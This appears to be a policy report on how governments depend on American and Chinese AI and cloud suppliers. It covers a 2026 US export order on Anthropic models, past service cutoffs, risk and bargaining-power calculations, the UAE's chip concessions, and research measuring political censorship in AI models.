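The legal dispute is about whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers that Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence because a product may reach certain foreign military intelligence users. The department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to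 particular buyers in China, but had never used one to impose a licence requirement covering every foreigner.

The main argument against the order is that customers who type questions into Fable 5 receive only answers, never the model. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the same department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares the model with ordinary software. Export rules let companies show foreigners in the United States a program in the form that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer could work back from it to the original code. The risk that someone could copy a model by collecting its answers therefore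 looks like a weak reason to treat each answer as an export of the model.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible on its face. Export law covers any "information necessary" for developing or using controlled items, and a model's answers could include such information, for instance by helping someone build cyberattack tools. This would justify controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use, unless the safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

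An American customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce dropped the order a week later. The timing matters more to a dependent state than the legal argument. Anthropic obeyed within hours, while a court challenge normally takes weeks or months, so an unlawful order could do all its damage before a judge ruled.

### How allied governments reacted

Britain asked for an exemption over the first weekend and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. At that week's G7 summit in Evian, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi called for broad access to American models. French president Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney drew a similar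 lesson about relying too much on certain models.

France announced the most concrete changes. On 16 June its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said the civil service would adopt a tool built on models from the French company Mistral, and that the domestic intelligence agency had chosen another French firm, ChapsVision, to replace the American company Palantir. Bergen and Nussbaum, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*, report that Palantir replied the same day that its contract remained fully in effect. Choosing an intelligence supplier takes longer than the four days since the order, so Lecornu probably used the order as an occasion to announce plans already under way.

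Several French politicians called the order a "kill switch" against Europe. Christakis disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*. Washington first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans, and export control was probably the only power it could use immediately. That power applies to foreigners, which would explain the order's wording. His account fits the known facts better than a plan to harm allies, but it doesn't make the risk look any smaller. If a government can lose a service by accident, in a quarrel between Washington and an American company, staying on good terms with Washington cannot protect it.

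### Four cases from 2025

The other routes are easier to see in four cases from the year before, although people dispute important facts in three of them.

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never stopped serving the court as a whole and that it had been in contact with the court during the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It remains disputed whether Microsoft closed the account or the court did so to protect its other services. Either way, the sanctions disrupted Khan's work and gave him no claim against Microsoft.

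Suppliers can also cut off more customers than sanctions require, to avoid risking a penalty. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union placed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi and got its services back within days. A customer may therefore have a better chance in its own courts when the supplier has acted out of caution than when it has obeyed a direct order.

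Microsoft was enforcing its own terms when it restricted an Israeli military unit's access to its services. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September the company said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the storage and AI services that a unit of Israel's defence ministry was using. It had checked its own business records without opening the customer's files, so the scale of the surveillance remains disputed. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data within days of the first article. If so, the public controversy gave the unit seven weeks' warning, and it had another place to store the data.

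Ukraine had no such warning when the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing in early March 2025, after a public quarrel between the two presidents. The satellite company Maxar confirmed on 7 March that Washington had suspended Ukrainian accounts in an American government programme that shares commercial satellite images. The United States agreed on 11 March to resume intelligence sharing, and access to the images returned soon afterwards. Reports differ on how far the pause contributed to Ukraine's retreat from the Russian region of Kursk that month. Ukraine received the images through an American government contract, so Washington could stop them whenever it wished, even though Maxar had not dropped Ukraine as a customer.

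For each service, a ministry should find out who holds the contract and who runs the computers. A service that an ally pays for or subsidises may have the least protection.

### What China could withhold

Beijing is not publicly known to have ordered a company to cut off a foreign government's access to an AI model, so any estimate of the risk has to rest on what China controls and how it has used its control of other goods. A government that rents a model or cloud from a Chinese company faces much the same risk of losing access as users of American services do. Beijing already requires permission to export some technologies, including, since 2020, certain recommendation algorithms.

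Beijing could not take back an open-weight model that a government had already downloaded, but the Chinese state or the developer could stop publishing new versions. For now, Chinese developers gain from publishing their models openly. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and promoted it as a model any organisation could run on its own hardware.

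China's leverage is strongest in physical goods. It refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, and leads in batteries, networking and power-grid equipment. Data centres need these goods whichever country's chips they use, so the tax office depends on China to some extent even if its cloud, model and chips are American. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and some foreign carmakers paused production for lack of parts. A similar measure would leave existing data centres running but would delay repairs and new construction, so its effects would take months to appear.

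A state that chooses a Chinese model could also lose access to it because of a US government decision. Kahn (2026) mentions in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that the United States might bar American firms from using Chinese models. If the tax office ran the model on an American cloud, the cloud company might then have to remove it.

### From a few cases to a yearly probability

There are too few cases to give an exact probability, but a ministry can estimate a range and see what affects it. Suppose the tax office wants to know how likely it is to suddenly lose the American model behind its assistant in any one year. It can separately estimate the chance of a blanket order like the one in June 2026 and the chance of a cutoff aimed at its own country.

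American companies have sold large language models to organisations on a wide scale for about four calendar years, 2023 to 2026. In one of those years, the US government ordered a company to withdraw a leading model from foreigners. That is a rate of 25 per cent, but one case is too little evidence to rely on. A common correction, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one to the number of years with such an order and two to the total number of years. This gives 2 out of 6, or 33 per cent. The correction keeps an analyst from concluding that an event is impossible because it has not happened yet, or certain because it has happened every year.

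The office can find the range by asking which yearly chances would make this record of one bad year in four surprising. If the chance were 2.6 per cent, four years would contain at least one bad year only one time in ten. If it were 68 per cent, four years would contain at most one bad year only one time in ten. Anything between the two is reasonably consistent with the record.

Most blanket orders would not cover the model the tax office uses. The June order covered two models that had been out for three days, so few public services can have depended on them. The office might guess that an order has a 20 per cent chance of covering its model, and test 10 and 50 per cent as lower and upper limits. It can improve this guess by checking whether its software moves to new models automatically.

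The office can estimate how often cuts are aimed at one country by counting the states affected. In 2025 and 2026, two of the world's roughly 190 states, Israel and Ukraine, publicly lost part of an American cloud or data service because of a decision aimed at them. Two cases in 380 state-years (190 states over two years) is a rate of about 0.5 per cent a year. The same test for surprise gives a range of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent.

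| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington withdraws a leading model from foreign users | 2.6% | 33% | 68% |
| The order covers the model the office uses | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| The office loses its model through a blanket order (the two rows above multiplied) | 0.3% | 7% | 34% |
| The office loses its model through a cut aimed at its country | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| The office loses its model in either way | 0.4% | 7% | 35% |

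A 7 per cent chance each year adds up to about 30 per cent over a five-year contract, if each year is independent of the others. The range of 0.4 to 35 per cent a year is wide because the evidence is thin, and a precise figure from a consultant or a supplier should raise suspicion. The office should take any precaution that is worth its price at 0.4 per cent a year, and can drop any that is not worth its price even at 35 per cent. Only the precautions in between need a closer estimate.

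The estimate also depends on which years are counted. Someone who thinks that only the present US administration would act this way would use 2025 and 2026, one of which had a withdrawal, and the correction gives 50 per cent. No order has withdrawn a hyperscaler's ordinary cloud services from all foreign customers since at least 2015, so for those twelve years the correction gives 1 in 14, or 7 per cent. This is probably too high, since withdrawing a whole cloud would hurt American companies far more than withdrawing two new models did.

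States also differ more than the calculation allows. Israel and Ukraine were both at war, and Ukraine's president had just quarrelled with the American president. A country in a similar position should use a figure many times higher than 0.5 per cent, and a quiet ally perhaps a lower one. The count also leaves out undisclosed cuts. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) refers to earlier cases that were quieter and more targeted. If half of all cases stay hidden, the true rate is twice the visible one.

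The estimate should change with new evidence. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of models, which suggests Washington would use them again. But the June order alarmed allies and pushed some customers towards open-weight models. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch and other countries to develop alternatives. Officials who accept this have a reason to keep future orders short and narrow.

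### Losing updates slowly

Washington may need fewer sudden orders because it can now act before a model is released. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who receive it early. On the day of the second Lutnick letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. A foreign ministry left off such a list keeps the access it already has but must wait for a model that others are already using.

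In early June 2026 Anthropic agreed to give the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos 5. ENISA began testing the model only after months of talks, and by then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency could not use. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* gives these details. It also relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not include the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, in the checks before Mythos 5.1's release. No published order explains the delay or the omission, so they could reflect government pressure, the company's own caution or its commercial interests. British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

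A slow loss can cost more than a sudden one. If the tax assistant saves the office 10 million a year, a 19-day cutoff like the one in June would lose about 500,000. Suppose instead that the office keeps its model but receives no new versions, and the assistant's savings fall short of what newer models could deliver by 1 million in the first year, 2 million in the second and 3 million in the third. The total loss would be 6 million, more than eleven times that of the sudden cutoff. On these invented figures, the slow loss would have at least as high an expected cost even if it were only a tenth as likely.

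The comparison leaves out the backlog and missed deadlines that follow a sudden stop, which could be the larger harm for a service such as emergency calls. A slow loss also gives the office time to switch. But for a team that defends government networks, being a version behind can be dangerous from the first day, because attackers may have the newer tool. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a test from July 2026 in which the strongest closed models broke through a simulated company network in six or seven out of ten attempts, while a leading Chinese open-weight model did so in one out of ten. Defenders with only the weaker model could not expect to find every flaw that an attacker with the stronger one would.

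Gradual loss of access is also harder to notice, because nobody announces it. For each important supplier, a ministry can record when each new version was released, when American customers received it and when the ministry did. It can also note any features, higher usage limits or security fixes that arrived late or not at all. If the ministry's delay behind American customers grows from two weeks to three months over a few releases, it should raise its estimate of the risk, even if its service has never stopped.

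## Working out how dependence changes bargaining power

A supplier state can use the possibility of a cut-off to demand something in return for continued access. How much it can demand depends on how much worse off the dependent state would be without the supplier. A government can estimate that loss with a short formula and a few figures about its own spending, then compare it with the demand it faces.

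### From trade shares to bargaining power

The economist Albert Hirschman published the founding work on the subject, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, in 1945 to explain how Germany had put economic pressure on its smaller neighbours before the Second World War. When a small country does most of its trade with a large one, an interruption can ruin the small country but only inconvenience the large one, so the large one can ask for political favours. Hirschman advised small countries against "too large a share of their trade with any single great trading country". He also devised an index of concentration that competition authorities still use. Political scientists built a field on his theory, while economists neglected it and remembered the index, as Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger recount in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (2025).

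In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named a modern form of this power "weaponised interdependence". They studied networks, such as payment systems, in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can pressure countries that trade little with it. The United States did this when it threatened to cut European banks off from dollar payments unless they stopped financing trade between Iran and other countries, which European law allowed. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that an AI model can be a hub too.

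Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, turned these ideas into something a government can calculate. A state that receives a demand can accept it and keep its access, or refuse and rely on its best alternative. It will accept only if complying leaves it better off than losing access would. The supplier state's power is therefore the difference between how well off the dependent state is with access and without it. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States threatened to withdraw its support for the pound, and Britain pulled its troops out of the canal zone, presumably because a currency crisis would have been worse.

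A supplier state can widen the gap between access and the alternative. It can make access more attractive, for instance by subsidising its cloud companies' prices, or make the alternative worse by insisting that customers remove a rival's equipment. A dependent state should care more about how well off it ends up than about the size of the gap. A tax office that replaced a good American AI assistant with a bad domestic one would reduce Washington's power over it but serve taxpayers worse.

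The gap also covers more than AI. A government can threaten to withhold payment systems, chips and military aid together, which Clayton and his co-authors call a joint threat. Such threats go well beyond the price rises that a locked-in ministry might face from a company. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, says that power at the upstream end of the stack takes the form of an export licence "rather than a price".

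### A formula for the gap

The calculation uses w, the share of spending that goes to the supplier state's products, and e, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a buyer replaces one product with another. If e is 3 and one supplier's price rises by 1 per cent relative to the others, the buyer reduces the quantity it buys from that supplier by about 3 per cent relative to the others.

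Economists often assume that e stays constant whatever the prices. The cost C of producing a service then follows from C^(1−e) = the sum of a × p^(1−e) over all inputs, where p is an input's price and a reflects how useful it is. Each input's share of spending equals its term divided by the sum. Losing an input has the same effect as an infinite price, and when e is above 1 an infinite price makes that input's term zero. The sum shrinks to 1 − w of its former size, so the new cost divided by the old one, raised to the power 1 − e, equals 1 − w. Rearranging gives the multiple by which the cost rises:

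(1 − w)^(−1/(e−1))

At e = 3 the exponent is −1/2, so the multiple is 1/√(1 − w). The table gives results for three values of e.

| Share of spending lost (w) | e = 2 | e = 3 | e = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| 85% | 6.67 | 2.58 | 1.46 |
| 95% | 20.00 | 4.47 | 1.82 |

Suppose the tax office spends 10 million a year on its AI assistant and e is 3. If half the money goes to American suppliers, losing them would raise the cost of the same service to 14.1 million, an increase of 4.1 million. If their share is 85 per cent, the increase is 15.8 million, and at 95 per cent it is 34.7 million.

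Cutting the American share matters most when that share is highest, because the remaining suppliers have to replace everything the American ones provided. A supplier with 5 per cent of the budget would have to replace products that took up nineteen times its own share, compared with less than six times for a supplier with 15 per cent. Cutting the American share from 95 to 85 per cent reduces the tax office's gap by 18.9 million, but a cut from 50 to 40 per cent reduces it by only 1.2 million.

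The new supplier gains much less power than the old one loses. At e = 3, an office that buys 90 per cent of its stack from the United States and 10 per cent from China would see its costs rise by 216 per cent if it lost the American part and 5 per cent if it lost the Chinese part. With an 80–20 split, the figures would be 124 and 12 per cent.

The formula can overstate the loss, because a government would not pay 44.7 million for a service that clerks could provide for 20 million. With clerks as the fallback, the gap is 10 million. The formula can also understate the loss, because it is accurate only if the remaining suppliers can sell any amount at today's prices. That condition is roughly met if Washington cuts off one small country. If it cuts off every foreign customer at once, they will all turn to the same few alternatives, which may run out of capacity.

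The share also has to be measured separately for each layer of the stack. An office that splits its questions equally between an American and a French model has w = 50 per cent for models. If both models run on one American cloud, w is 100 per cent for the cloud, and an order to suspend the cloud service would stop both models.

### The economists' own measure

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger developed a fuller version to compare whole countries. It appears in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), and it contains the formula above as the part that deals with foreign suppliers. For each sector of the economy, the loss of profits, measured in logarithms, is:

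4 × s × 1/(1−h) × ln[1 − f + f × (1−w)^((h−1)/(e−1))]

Here s is the sector's share of all spending on inputs, f is the part of that spending that goes abroad, and w is now the supplier state's share of the foreign part only. The elasticity between home and foreign products is h. The 4 comes from the paper's assumption about how output grows with inputs. The paper sets h at half of e, on the grounds that a domestic product replaces a foreign one less well than another foreign product does.

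In a hypothetical country, AI accounts for 2 per cent of spending on inputs. The country buys 80 per cent of its AI abroad, 95 per cent of that from the United States, and e is 3. Losing American suppliers would make foreign AI 4.47 times as expensive, as in the simple version. Because the country also has domestic suppliers, the cost of all AI would rise less, to 2.99 times its old level. Profits would fall by about 8 per cent. Since profits are about a fifth of income under these assumptions, national income would fall by about 1.7 per cent.

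If the country enters its overall American share of 76 per cent, the simple formula gives a multiple of 2.04 instead of 2.99, because it treats domestic products as equally good replacements. A ministry with a weak national supplier should therefore calculate the foreign part separately or use a lower e.

Applied to trade data for 2019, the measure shows why the United States so often uses financial sanctions. American power over other countries came largely from financial services, while Chinese power came almost entirely from manufactured goods. Most countries spend little on finance, but the United States and its allies often supplied over 80 or 90 per cent of the financial services they imported, and these are hard to replace. The calculation uses an elasticity of 1.78 for finance and 6 for other goods, so at a 95 per cent share the simple multiple is 46.6 for finance and 1.82 for goods.

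They did not estimate the elasticity e for AI. The evidence on switching suggests that e varies greatly between layers of the stack, so a single figure for AI would average very different values. A model behind a standard interface is easy to replace, so its e is probably high. For a cloud's identity system, e may be close to the figure for finance, or lower.

### Why a threat is strongest at the start

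Switching costs make e low at first, and as e falls toward 1, losing even a small share becomes ruinous. In the week after a cut-off, the tax office cannot replace its identity system however much it pays, because nobody can rewrite and test the connected programs that quickly. A year later the office has new code, trained staff and a signed contract, and e is much higher. Clayton and colleagues' measure describes this later stage because it assumes that buyers have had time to rearrange their purchases.

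Marciniak similarly argues that the power of a chokepoint in chips or equipment depends on existing stocks and on how long it takes to qualify a replacement and build new factories, as well as on market share.

The next table applies this to the tax office's assistant, which costs 10 million a year. The elasticities are guesses, and they rise with time. The amounts are the extra cost of keeping the same service.

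| Time since the cut-off | e | Extra cost if w = 85%, millions | Extra cost if w = 75%, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 months | 2 | 28.3 | 15.0 |
| Next 18 months | 3 | 23.7 | 15.0 |
| Next 3 years | 6 | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| Five years in total | | 65.9 | 39.6 |

At 85 per cent, the first six months of a cutoff account for 43 per cent of the five-year loss. A supplier state can therefore make a strong threat without planning a long cutoff.

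Suppose a government runs 20 such services, at 200 million a year, and Washington asks it to drop a tax on digital companies that raises 350 million a year. Over two years, dropping the tax would cost 700 million. Losing the American suppliers would cost 1,041 million at an 85 per cent share, so the government should give in. If it had already moved another 10 per cent of its spending elsewhere, losing them would cost 600 million and it could refuse.

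The time horizon can also change the answer. Over five years, the tax is worth 1,750 million and the cut-off costs 1,318 million even at the higher share, so the government should refuse. A government that looks only as far as the next election is easier to pressure, because most of the harm comes early while the tax keeps raising revenue.

### Dependence and negotiations

Researchers can test part of this theory with trade data. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, measured how much each country depended on every other country's exports from 2001 to 2021. They gave more weight to goods with few substitutes and subtracted dependence in the other direction, since a target can threaten to retaliate. They then matched the results with 19 million recorded events between pairs of governments, from requests for talks to military threats.

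When one country's power over another rose by one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference in the data), engagement and negotiation between them rose by 38.4 per cent the following year. Measured at the median, the increase was 18.8 per cent. The effect was larger in sectors where buyers find it hard to switch, as expected from the formula.

Trade might have risen because two governments were already talking more, so Liu and Yang predicted changes in power from what each country imported before 2000 and how its suppliers' exports to the rest of the world grew afterwards. The result held, which makes a causal reading fairly convincing. But the data show only that governments dealt with each other more, not which one gave way, and most of the events had nothing to do with trade. The effects were strongest for goods such as chemicals and electrical machinery, so the finding applies to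 cloud services and AI models only by analogy.

The study gives two older examples of shares of supply at which threats work. In 2010, during a territorial dispute, China halted exports of critical minerals to Japan, which bought about 87 per cent of its supply from China. When Arab oil producers imposed their embargo in 1973, the United States was getting nearly 35 per cent of its imported oil from OPEC, which also included non-Arab producers. The embargo still did serious damage, probably in part because short-run elasticity was low and drivers could not quickly replace petrol.

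### What the United Arab Emirates accepted for chips

Individual cases show which side made concessions, but a supplier state usually has several sources of leverage at once. One way to tell which of them mattered is to look at what the supplier threatened to withhold and what it released after the concessions. By that test, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the clearest case of dependence on AI technology leading to concessions.

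G42, the group behind Abu Dhabi's government cloud, made most of the concessions to Washington. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* traces them from 2024. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the official text of a US rule, sets out the terms of the latest step.

| Date | What the UAE or G42 accepted | What it received |
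|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | G42 removed Huawei equipment, moved work to Microsoft's cloud and gave Microsoft audit rights | $1.5 billion from Microsoft |
| May 2025 | The UAE promised to match its AI investments at home with investments in US data centres | A framework for chip exports and a five-gigawatt campus |
| November 2025 | G42 accepted US security and reporting requirements | Permission to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips |
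| Early 2026 | G42 worked on a system to show US officials who uses its computers | A US commitment to continued chip access |
| July 2026 | G42 and its subsidiary Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again | Licence-free chips for the government and named companies |

The United States approved chip exports to the UAE in stages. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced that G42 would lead a consortium with American partners to build the campus. Yet the first export approvals covered a limited set of companies and reportedly left G42 out. G42 responded by stressing its safeguards against diversion to China, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). The department approved exports to G42 in November, with what it called "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as Pietsch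 reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025).

Accounts differ on how far the monitoring went. In February 2026 a US official, Jacob Helberg, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture" of its computing clusters. A State Department statement in April, quoted in Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), described G42 and its partners as still "exploring" it. In the same statement, the department offered continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", which ties the concession on monitoring directly to chip access.

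The UAE's outside option was poor. Huawei, the obvious alternative, makes less than a twentieth as much computing power as Nvidia, so a country that wants hundreds of thousands of chips a year could not have bought them from China at any price. This corresponds to a share above 95 per cent, where the gap is very wide and the supplier state can ask for something as intrusive as a change of ownership. Bloomberg has reported that G42's executives held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

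Defence explains much of why the United States gave the UAE better terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the July upgrade to the UAE's military partnership with the United States, including its support in the war with Iran. The Federal Register text also mentions more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The same rule still kept a deadline on G42's access to chips, so Emirati help in the war did not remove the dependence.

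Politics may have played a part too. At the February hearing, Democrats brought up a deal in which a company linked to G42's chairman bought 49 per cent of a Trump family cryptocurrency venture. Helberg rejected the suggestion that the deal had secured technology the UAE could not otherwise have had, and nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

The rule gives the UAE's government better terms than its companies. Government agencies can receive the chips without a licence and without an end date, but the approval does not cover state-owned corporations or contractors. A ministry that relies on G42's data centres could keep using the chips already there, but it could not count on G42 to add more after April 2027.

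The US government also sets the starting point for bargaining, because a supplier state that can impose a limit can offer to lift it in exchange for something. A rule that the Biden administration adopted in January 2025 would have capped the number of advanced chips the UAE could receive. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before it announced the partnership. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee cite an estimate that this would let the UAE receive three or four times as many chips as before. The committee's minority opposed the deal, so the figure comes from its critics, but the order of events is not in dispute.

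### Pressure over European networks and digital rules

The United States also pressed European firms and governments to stop buying telecommunications equipment from Huawei. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses this case to ask whether a supplier state gains more by threatening firms or their government. Each firm that drops Huawei makes Huawei's equipment less useful to the firms that still use it, but a firm considers only its own costs when it decides. Pressure on many small firms can therefore achieve more than the same pressure on a government that considers the effect on all of them. But a threat to one industry can win a concession in another if it is aimed at the government.

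A dependent state should therefore add up what its companies, as well as its ministries, could lose. The Huawei case is weaker evidence of how much American pressure achieved, because the economists use it to illustrate a model and European governments had their own security worries about Chinese equipment.

Tariffs were the main source of American pressure in the dispute over European digital rules. A joint statement of 21 August 2025 set a 15 per cent ceiling on American tariffs for most European goods. In it, the European Union confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate, and said that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Four days later, President Trump threatened countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory with both tariffs and restrictions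 on exports of American technology and chips. This combination made it a joint threat of the kind that Clayton and his colleagues describe.

The EU gave up little in its concession on network fees, since it had never adopted them. It kept its main digital laws, and in September the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business. The EU gained lower tariffs, and its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended the deal partly by pointing to security and Ukraine. Dependence on American chips and clouds may have made European negotiators more cautious, but the published terms can be explained without it.

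Canada gave up more for similar reasons. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, and two days later Canada dropped the tax. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States. This dependence on a single large customer is the kind Hirschman described, and it would have existed even if all of Canada's ministries had run on Canadian software.

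Marciniak notes that dependence on foreign providers may also limit a government's choices even without formal coercion. An official who drops a proposal because it might annoy Washington leaves no statement to analyse, so a list of public disputes probably misses some of the influence that comes from supplying technology.

### Whether using a threat destroys it

Sceptics doubt that supplier states can make much use of this power without hurting themselves, so they consider dependence safer than it looks. Cutting customers off would reduce American companies' foreign revenue, and every threat gives customers a reason to find another supplier.

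In Clayton and colleagues' model, a supplier state can gain from binding itself to rules that limit its own threats, because other countries then stay in its network. Under the formula, if a threat leads the tax office to cut its American share from 95 to 85 per cent, Washington loses more than half its power over the office. A further cut to 75 per cent brings the total loss to about 71 per cent.

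Liu and Yang found that governments do react in this way. They studied how trade with a country's partners responded when a close election changed that country's foreign policy. When relations got worse, the partners imported less from the country, which reduced its power over them. But this evidence is again about goods, and buyers of goods can often find another seller within a few years.

The strongest example in technology is China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that controls on advanced chips did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model at a much lower price than its American competitors, or Huawei from launching an advanced phone in 2023. Smugglers have also moved chips through third countries. The article acknowledges that the controls still limited Chinese companies' computing power. With a huge domestic market, its own chip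 designers and a government willing to pay for substitutes, China can respond to a threat in ways that a state with five million people cannot.

Evidence from smaller dependent states is thinner. After the June 2026 order, the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that countries might reject the American stack and turn to Chinese AI. But France had probably already planned its move to Mistral, and the price and open licences of Chinese models would attract users even without the order. The UAE instead tied itself more closely to American companies.

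The UAE may have stayed with the US AI stack because Washington mostly offered rewards. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* distinguishes threats, which make refusal worse, from inducements, which make acceptance better. Threats give the target a reason to prepare alternatives in advance, while inducements leave its outside option unchanged, so it has less reason to change its plans. Each new permission gave the UAE more chips, and it kept seeking the next one.

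Revenue restrains Washington, but unevenly. During President Trump's second term, the United States relaxed its controls on some advanced Nvidia chips while putting a 25 per cent tariff on them, which suggests that revenue matters even in its policy towards China. Freifeld, in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026), reported that the July rule for the UAE would create revenue opportunities for American technology companies. But when the government decides to restrict exports, the companies lose the sales. The cost to American business did not prevent the June 2026 order, though it may have helped to shorten it.

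The size of the customer also affects bargaining power. Cutting off every foreign user would cost the supplier state a large part of its AI industry's income, which gives it a strong reason to stop soon, but cutting off the tax office of one small country would cost it almost nothing. If that country pays American suppliers 170 million a year for its 20 services, the lost revenue is tiny for a hyperscaler, while the country would lose more than 1,000 million over two years.

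## Checking whose values the system follows

A supplier can influence a government without cutting off its access or threatening it. Suppose an asylum office uses a foreign model to summarise conditions in applicants' home countries. If the summaries leave out a detention camp, caseworkers may wrongly reject some claims and never learn of the omission.

Foreign values can enter a public service through the model's answers, the supplier's terms of use, or demands that the supplier's home government makes on the supplier, and each of these needs its own check.

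| Channel | Example in a public service | Who can change it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model answers or refuses | A summary for the asylum office omits a detention camp | The supplier, through training and filters | Put the same questions to it regularly |
| What the supplier's terms forbid | A police force finds that its planned surveillance system breaks the terms | The supplier, by editing the terms | Compare the terms with a list of current and planned uses |
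| What the supplier state requires | A law makes the supplier remove a subject from its model's answers | The supplier state | Read its laws and watch for new orders |

When a state imposes requirements on what an AI model says, users often see only an ordinary answer. The medical article *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that when someone asked the Chinese model DeepSeek about past failings in China's public health system, it recommended focusing on "positive achievements and continuous improvements". A health ministry could not tell from this reply whether it came from a legal requirement, the company's caution or the training data.

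The model's values matter much more in some services than in others. When the plumber asks about her van, the answer comes from the tax office's own guidance, so the model's politics hardly affect it. They could have much more influence on answers about asylum, schools, public health, elections and foreign affairs.

### How researchers compared the models

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) and *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counted models' refusals. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026; later updated as *Model Audit*) and *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) measured how favourably models describe politicians and institutions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation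 (CAISI) measured how often models' answers agree with misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party.

| Source | Models | Questions | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | 4 Chinese, 5 American, from 2023 and 2025 | 145 on Chinese politics, asked 100 times each, in Chinese and English | Keywords for refusals, plus a check for completely wrong answers |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 Chinese, 4 American, 2 small open-weight | 216 requests for help with lawful political activity | Two AI reviewers, which the team checked against people on 480 answers |
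| *Model Audit* | 7 American, 2 Chinese | 828 on leaders, countries and institutions, in Chinese and English | Six models pick the more favourable of two answers |
| Buyl and colleagues | 19 from the US, China, Europe, Russia and the Middle East | 3,991 political figures, in six languages | Each model rates its own description on a five-point scale |
| CAISI, September 2025 | 3 from DeepSeek, 4 American | 190 on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations | Share of misleading party claims that the answers agree with |

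### What they found

Chinese models refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than American models do. When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the questions, including about 36 per cent for DeepSeek, while the American models refused less than 3 per cent. The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot explain all of it. Wrong answers are harder to spot than refusals. One Chinese model, for example, described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

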